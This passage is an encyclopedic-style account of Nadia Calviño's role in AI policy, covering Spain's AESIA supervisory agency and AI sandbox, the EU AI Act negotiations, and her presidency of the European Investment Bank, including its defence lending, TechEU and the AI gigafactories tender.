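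The regional government of Andalusia called the choice of A Coruña as the agency's seat "partisan". Granada's city council and university each appealed to the Supreme Court (BOE, 2023). The court refused the council's request for interim measures because it saw no risk of an irreversible situation. It later ruled on the case, and A Coruña kept the agency. Granada's mayor called the judgment "unjust", according to Ahora Granada's *La alcaldesa de Granada califica la sentencia del Supremo sobre la Aesia*.

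The cabinet approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023, which Calviño and the finance minister, Montero, had jointly proposed. Under BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), AESIA can inspect AI systems and impose penalties under EU law. It also advises public bodies and companies, trains people, runs test programmes and offers voluntary certificates. The health authorities remain responsible for medical products, and the labour inspectorate for working conditions.

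The agency's independence is limited. The secretary of state for AI chairs it and proposes its director. The statute gave the economy ministry five of the nine seats on the governing board, counting the chair, and let the minister appoint the other members. The same ministry was paying companies to adopt AI. The government also used AI itself. The May 2023 report describes models that look for false invoices and suspicious sick leave, and one for labour inspections that could open penalty proceedings. The statute provides for "technical independence", but a supervisor run from within a ministry may find it harder to challenge the government's own systems.

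AESIA also had no law to enforce in 2023, because the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. In the meantime, the agency's statute provided for voluntary supervision through quality seals and codes of practice. Creating the agency early gave Spain time to recruit staff and prepare guidance, but the agency spent much of that time getting set up.

The statute required the governing board to hold its first meeting by early December 2023 and appoint a director at that meeting. By August 2024 a director, Ignasi Belda, was signing official notices, but from Madrid (BOE, 2024). A Coruña was supposed to hand over La Terraza, the building it had offered, when the cabinet approved the statute. The two sides did not sign the agreement until 18 June 2024 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024), and the building then needed a full renovation. Staff worked from home until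 February 2025, when they moved into a temporary office in the city (esmartcity.es, 2025). By September 2026 the agency was in La Terraza.

The agency has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). That is the AI Act's fixed maximum for banned uses, but large companies can be fined more because the Act also allows fines based on a percentage of turnover. However, the Act leaves detailed penalty rules to national law, and the Spanish government did not approve its AI bill until 26 May 2026.

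The agency's announcements in the autumn of 2026 concerned advice and training. It hosted officials from Poland and Lithuania who wanted help applying the AI Act (Código Cero, *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania*, 2026). It also planned courses and AI literacy projects with the local university (Universidade da Coruña, *A UDC e a AESIA preparan proxectos comúns*, 2026). Alberto Gago, who had succeeded Belda as director, told companies that regulation should be a competitive advantage and not a barrier to innovation (Código Cero, *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor*, 2026). He also rejected the idea that AI was out of control, while calling for more transparency and responsibility (Europa Press, *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"*, 2026).

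Other authorities also police AI in Spain. In October 2026, the data protection agency issued warnings to two town councils about video surveillance projects with AI functions (AEPD, 2026). That agency had decades of experience and an established body of privacy law to apply, while AESIA was applying a new regulation that had only partly taken effect.

### The test programme

A regulatory sandbox lets companies work out how to comply with rules with guidance from the authorities. Calviño and Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, opened the launch of Spain's AI sandbox by video on 27 June 2022, according to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2022). The sandbox was meant to apply the draft AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to real products and turn the lessons into guides, mainly for small firms. Other member states could follow or join.

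European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022) gives the original timetable and a budget of about €4.3 million over three years. The government's progress report later gave the same sum for the sandbox and the quality seal together. The programme fell far behind:

| Step | Plan in June 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Decree allowing the ministry to invite companies | No date given | 7 November 2023 |
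| Close of applications | No date given | 30 January 2025 |
| Start of tests | October 2022 | April 2025 |
| Results | Second half of 2023 | Guides published by June 2026 |

The official announcements do not explain the delay, but the sequence of events suggests some causes. The ministry needed a decree before it could invite companies, and it was still working on one in May 2023, seven months after the tests should have begun. The plan to begin testing within four months of the launch was therefore unrealistic from the start. The Commission, Parliament and Council were also still negotiating the AI Act when the cabinet approved the decree (esmartcity.es, 2023), so companies testing against the 2022 draft would have prepared for requirements that might never become law.

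Calviño and Artigas were responsible for the first year of delay, but most of the rest came later. Calviño lost the digital portfolio two weeks after the cabinet approved the decree, and the deadline for applications came almost 15 months later. In that time AI policy moved to a new ministry, which changed ministers in September 2024.

The ministry provisionally chose 12 systems from 44 applications (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas*, 2025). They covered several of the most disputed uses of AI, such as assessing people's credit from their bank transactions, recognising faces in crowds and ranking applicants on InfoJobs, a recruitment website. Airbus entered an assistant, built on Google's Gemini model, that answers workers' questions about operating instructions. Another system monitors patients by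 telephone, and another transcribes emergency calls in Galicia.

The companies first received training on their obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally got help with compliance. Eleven of the 12 systems completed the programme, which closed on 12 June 2026, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

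Because of the delay, the sandbox served only part of its purpose. Spain and the Commission had wanted evidence from real products while the EU was preparing its rules, but the first tests began eight months after the AI Act entered into force. The guides are still useful to companies because the official technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready in June 2026. But they are based on a small sample, and in its account of the closing event the ministry did not say which requirements companies found hardest or what compliance cost them. AESIA plans further sandboxes under the Spanish AI bill.

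### The AI Act and Calviño's public position

Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council from July to December 2023. The presiding country chairs most meetings of ministers and negotiates with Parliament for all the governments. Spain wanted to push the AI Act forward and to create a global body to supervise AI, according to The Diplomat, a Spanish foreign affairs news site.

Member states had agreed on a common position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and wanted to ban more uses of AI, including some biometric identification and emotion recognition systems, according to *Nota informativa* (2023), a briefing by the Spanish technology industry association DigitalES. The hardest disputes that autumn were over police use of facial recognition and over general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. In November France,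 Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for those models and proposed that developers regulate themselves.

Artigas led the negotiations for the Council. On 21 November, while the talks were still under way, a new Spanish government took office. Calviño kept the economy portfolio, but digital policy went to José Luis Escrivá, the new minister for digital transformation. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that included binding rules for general-purpose models. Calviño deserves some credit for the preparation, since her ministry had handled the legislation for most of the presidency. Credit for the final compromises belongs more to Artigas, who negotiated them, and to the other governments and Parliament, which had to accept them.

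The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems.

Calviño treated AI regulation as part of international economic cooperation. During the presidency she met the US ambassador, Julissa Reynoso, and wrote on X that the meeting would "strengthen our cooperation in the regulation of Artificial Intelligence", The Diplomat reported. Her post also listed semiconductors, the audiovisual industry and development finance.

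The government's May 2023 report describes the policy she oversaw more fully, though not in her own words. It presents AI as a way to modernise the economy and argues that regulation would create the trust that companies needed to adopt it. It calls for training to help people move into new kinds of work. It warns that AI could affect "the functioning of democracy itself", and its examples of risk are inaccurate results that endanger people, discrimination, and the manipulation or polarisation of opinion. It does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems.

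## President of the European Investment Bank since January 2024

Calviño's term as president of the EIB began on 1 January 2024 and lasts six years. The bank, based in Luxembourg, is one of the largest public lenders in the world. It finances railways, power grids, hospitals and companies, mostly inside the EU, and lends to small firms through commercial banks. The president also speaks for the EIB Group, which includes the European Investment Fund, a specialist in financing smaller firms and venture capital funds.

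### How the bank works

The EIB's owners, the 27 EU member states, have subscribed €248.8 billion of capital but paid in only 8.9% of it on average, about €22 billion, according to the European Investment Bank's *Statute and other treaty provisions* (2025). They must pay the rest if the bank needs it to meet its obligations. That commitment helps the bank keep a triple-A credit rating and borrow cheaply by selling bonds. It then lends the money at rates that have to cover its costs and risks and build up a reserve.

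The bank's statute allows it to lend only where money is not available elsewhere on reasonable terms, and bars it from financing a project that the host country's government opposes. When it lends for a company's investment, it must normally expect repayment from operating profits. The gearing ratio caps its outstanding loans and guarantees at a multiple of its capital and reserves.

| Body | Members | Main powers |
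|---|---|---|
| Board of Governors | 27 ministers, usually of finance | Sets general policy, capital and the lending cap; appoints the president |
| Board of Directors | One director from each country and one from the Commission | Approves loans and borrowing |
| Management Committee | The president and eight vice-presidents | Prepares those decisions and runs the bank from day to day |

Calviño chairs the Board of Directors but has no vote there. The only large power she holds alone is hiring and dismissing staff. She also represents the bank in court and in its dealings with others. She cannot approve a loan or change the cap, and the Management Committee decides its opinions on loans by majority. Her influence comes mainly from choosing which proposals the bank works on and persuading governments to support them. This is closer to her old job as a director-general than to her job as a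 minister.

### The contest to succeed Werner Hoyer

Werner Hoyer, a German liberal politician, had led the bank since 2012 and was finishing his second term. Five people competed to replace him in 2023:

| Candidate | Position | Home country's share of EIB capital |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia Calviño | Economy minister of Spain | 11.3% |
| Margrethe Vestager | EU competition commissioner, from Denmark | 2.6% |
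| Daniele Franco | Former economy minister of Italy | 18.8% |
| Teresa Czerwińska | EIB vice-president, from Poland | 4.6% |
| Thomas Östros | EIB vice-president, from Sweden | 3.5% |

The directors propose a president to the governors, and each board needs a qualified majority of 18 votes representing 68% of the capital. Germany, France and Italy each hold 18.8%, so any two of them can block a candidate. Together with Spain, the three hold 67.6%, just short of the threshold, and they would also need 14 other countries to reach 18 votes. In the Eurogroup election that Calviño lost in 2020, every country's vote had equal weight.

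Vestager, who had fined Google and ordered Apple to pay back taxes to Ireland, was the best-known rival. She took unpaid leave from the Commission to campaign. But Denmark held little of the bank's capital, and she needed the support of at least two of the three largest shareholders. Germany and France backed Calviño. The finance ministers agreed on Calviño at a meeting in Brussels on 8 December 2023, and she became the first woman and the first Spaniard to lead the bank. The vote after that was a formality. Governors normally make such appointments by correspondence, under the European Investment Bank's *Rules of procedure* (2023).

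The large countries had also supported Calviño in 2020, when she lost the Eurogroup vote. The different voting rule probably helped her this time, but she also needed the support of far more countries than the nine that reportedly voted for her then.

### A higher lending cap and more financing

Calviño's first big request to the governors was to raise the limit on the bank's lending. In June 2024 they backed an increase in this limit, known as the gearing ratio, from 250% to 290%, and the European Investment Bank (2024) asked them to vote formally on the necessary change to the statute by 9 August. The statute now lets the governors set the ratio by unanimous agreement, so future changes will not require another amendment.

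Calculated on the subscribed capital alone, the change allows about €100 billion more in outstanding loans and guarantees, without governments having to pay in new money. But the same capital now has to absorb the losses on a larger stock of loans.

| Year | New financing signed by the EIB Group |
|---|---|
| 2023, Hoyer's last year | €88 billion |
| 2024 | €89 billion |
| 2025 | €100 billion |

The figures cover contracts signed during the year, and borrowers may draw the money over several years. Financing barely grew in Calviño's first year, when many of the projects were already in preparation before she arrived. It rose by about 12% in 2025, after the governors raised the annual ceiling to €100 billion that June.

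### Defence lending

When Calviño took over, the bank did not finance weapons, ammunition or purely military facilities. It could support dual-use technology, such as drones or satellites with both civilian and military customers, but only if more than half of a project's expected revenue came from civilian use. As Russia's war in Ukraine entered its third year, many governments thought these rules far too cautious.

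In March 2024 the leaders of 14 EU countries called on the bank to go beyond dual-use projects. Two months later the directors set up a single office for security and defence clients and dropped the revenue test. Companies that sell mainly to armed forces could then qualify for the bank's financing, as long as the technology also had a civilian use.

In January 2025, nineteen leaders asked the bank to do more, including reviewing its list of excluded activities and considering bonds earmarked for defence. In March the directors agreed to finance purely military projects such as barracks, storage facilities and transport links for troops. They also removed the ceiling on the bank's security and defence programme but kept the ban on financing weapons and ammunition.

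The sums then grew quickly from a low base. Security and defence financing came to about €1 billion in 2024, and in June 2025 the bank set a target of 3.5% of its total financing for the year, or some €3.5 billion. It tripled the credit it offered to small suppliers through commercial banks, to €3 billion, and agreed to help pay for a base in Lithuania for a German brigade. In June 2026 it made a €3 billion loan to Airbus, about three times its entire security and defence financing in 2024. The loan is a poor measure of military lending, however, because Airbus makes airliners as well as military aircraft.

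Governments that wanted to go further argued that Europe was short of what the bank refused to finance, above all ammunition. They also worried that private banks and pension funds took the EIB's exclusions as a sign that the whole defence industry was unsuitable for investment. Calviño replied that the bank had to protect its credit rating and its access to investors, some of whom do not buy debt from institutions that finance arms. If its borrowing costs rose, every railway and hospital it financed would become more expensive. The EU has since created a separate programme of up to €150 billion in loans to governments for military purchases, which makes the bank's exclusions less serious.

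The bank kept its triple-A rating through the changes of 2024 and 2025, which is some evidence that Calviño was more cautious than necessary about lending for barracks and drones. It does not show how bondholders would react to loans for shells and missiles.

Peace groups and Counter Balance, a coalition of organisations that monitors public banks, made the opposite objection. In their view, a bank that was created to develop poorer regions and had more recently called itself the EU's climate bank was subsidising a profitable arms industry. Without the revenue test, they argued, it would be hard to keep public money out of weapons production. The bank pointed to its remaining exclusions and to the small share of financing involved, since almost 60% of its 2024 financing went to climate and environmental projects. This answers the concern about priorities better than the concern about tracing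 money, because a loan for a company's research budget frees up the company's own funds for other things, including products that the bank would not finance directly.

In June 2026, the governors endorsed the bank's new strategy of "increased financing and risk appetite" for energy autonomy, technological leadership, and security and defence, according to the European Investment Bank's *EU Finance Ministers back EIB Group strategy* (2026). Greater risk appetite matters most for technology, where borrowers often have no profits and little collateral.

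### TechEU

TechEU, which the bank launched in 2025, is its main programme for such companies. The EIB Group plans to provide €70 billion between 2025 and 2027 and expects other investors to bring the total to €250 billion. The programme covers several fields, including AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, biotechnology and clean energy.

The programme combines several kinds of finance because companies need different ones as they grow. The European Investment Fund puts money into venture capital funds, which choose young companies to invest in. The bank offers venture debt, a loan whose return depends partly on how well the company does, so that founders can keep more of their shares. Larger companies can take ordinary loans, and commercial banks that lend to innovative firms can get guarantees.

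The €250 billion figure assumes about €3.60 of total investment for every euro from the EIB Group, and some of the other investors might have put in their money anyway. In 2019, the European Court of Auditors found that the figures for an earlier EU investment programme run by the EIB had in some cases overstated the additional investment it produced.

### The agreement on AI gigafactories

The largest AI project in which Calviño has involved the bank is the European Commission's plan for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running advanced models. The Commission asked for expressions of interest in early 2025 and received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 countries (European Commission, *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories*, 2025). The submissions were not binding, and most still had to be developed into projects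 that a bank could finance.

On 4 December 2025 Calviño signed a memorandum of understanding on proposed gigafactories with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The bank would advise the groups behind the proposals on making them financeable, and would consider lending to those that the EU selected. It did not commit to any loan, and a gigafactory would still have to pass the bank's normal checks and win its directors' approval.

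Armangau reported in *European Investment Bank Group backs Commission's AI gigafactory plan* that the plan at that point was for four or five sites costing €20 billion, with around 70% of the money coming from private investors. Each would have about 100,000 AI chips, about four times as many as the "AI factories" the EU was already setting up. The Commission expected to open the formal call in January or February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality*.

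The EU's call for tenders for AI gigafactories opened on 30 July, by which time the plan had grown to seven sites and €30 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives minimum sizes of 75,000 advanced AI chips at each of four medium sites and 100,000 at each of three large ones. The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

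Companies must raise the money to build the AI gigafactories, while public authorities promise to buy computing time once a site is working. The EU's purchases can equal up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match them, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Only €1 billion of EU money is firm. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next seven-year budget, which governments have yet to agree on. For each large site, this means up to €200 million from the EU in the first phase and up to €800 million more in the second, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

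The original deadline was 12 November 2026, but the organisers moved it before it arrived:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2026 | Press reports that no bids have come in and that the deadline is now 3 December |
| 5 November | Deadline for the medium sites moves to 4 February 2027; bidders must resubmit anything already filed |
| 12 November | The original deadline passes with the call still open |
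| Late November | Deadline for the large sites moves to 30 December |

Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported no bids in October, but this is weak evidence on its own because companies usually file large tenders at the last moment. The November notice from EuroHPC JU, the EU supercomputing body that runs the tender, is more informative. *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explained that member states needed more time to get the money through their national budgets. It gave no number of bids and cancelled all earlier submissions for technical reasons. The Commission had hoped to choose winners around the start of 2027, which is no longer possible for the medium sites. Until it chooses them, the EIB has no selected gigafactory to lend to.

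### Doubts about demand, cost and imported chips

Some likely bidders doubt that they could make money. Tim Höttges, the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, said in November 2026 that the company was "somewhat disappointed" by the tender. It had expected public customers to guarantee use of 30 to 35% of a site, but Höttges calculated that the terms would guarantee 10 to 15% at most. Operators would also have to reserve 60% of capacity for the public sector, which would be expensive if it stood idle. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Höttges said investors could not finance this at present.

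Höttges has an interest in better terms, and Deutsche Telekom's experience suggests that demand exists. Its AI computing centre in Munich opened in February 2026 and sold out within months, with customers including Siemens and Daimler Truck. The company is now doubling the number of chips there. But the centre is much smaller than a gigafactory, and a company can expand it in steps as customers sign up.

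Other companies have also hesitated. Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos have withdrawn from a bid planned by the German construction group Hochtief, according to a Handelsblatt report summarised in Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht*. All three declined to comment, and Hochtief may still find other partners.

These doubts affect what the EIB can do. A loan from the bank could make a gigafactory cheaper to build and reassure private lenders, but it would not bring in customers. If the operator cannot show that it will earn enough to repay, the bank's rules make an ordinary loan difficult. The EIB could take more risk, as its governors asked in June, but it would then bear more of the loss if the computing time went unsold.

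Open Future, a European think tank, raises a different objection. To fill the sites, the tender lets large foreign cloud companies become anchor customers, and the services they run there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". The companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to include the American ones the EU wants to depend on less, although the tender requires a plan for attracting more European customers over time. Open Future also questions whether European AI developers will need centres this large.

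The chips will also be mostly American because Europe does not make such chips at scale, as Virkkunen acknowledged when she signed the agreement with Calviño. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) notes both the dependence on American chips and the small amount of guaranteed money. Computing centres in Europe would let the EU control who uses them and under which laws, but would not protect it from US restrictions on exports of new chips or from high prices.

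Even at full size, the programme is small by international standards. The EU hopes to raise €30 billion for all seven sites, whereas Stargate, the American joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, announced plans in January 2025 to invest up to $500 billion over four years.

### What Calviño says about AI

As president, Calviño has talked about AI mainly as something Europe has to finance. She usually argues that Europe has the researchers, companies and savings, but that its technology firms often turn to American investors when they need large sums, and she presents TechEU as the answer. She extends this argument from competitiveness to sovereignty when she says that Europe should not rely on others for critical technology. Virkkunen made the same case for the gigafactories in December 2025, calling them "the backbone of Europe’s future AI infrastructure".

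Jobs and safety have been much less prominent in her statements about AI, partly because of her office. Her ministry in Madrid set up an AI supervisor and prepared companies for the AI Act, whereas the EIB is not a regulator. But it decides which projects to finance and on what conditions, so it could ask the operator of a gigafactory how it would secure the models trained there or prevent their misuse. The agreement Calviño signed covers advice and finance, and leaves such questions to the Commission and the terms of the tender.
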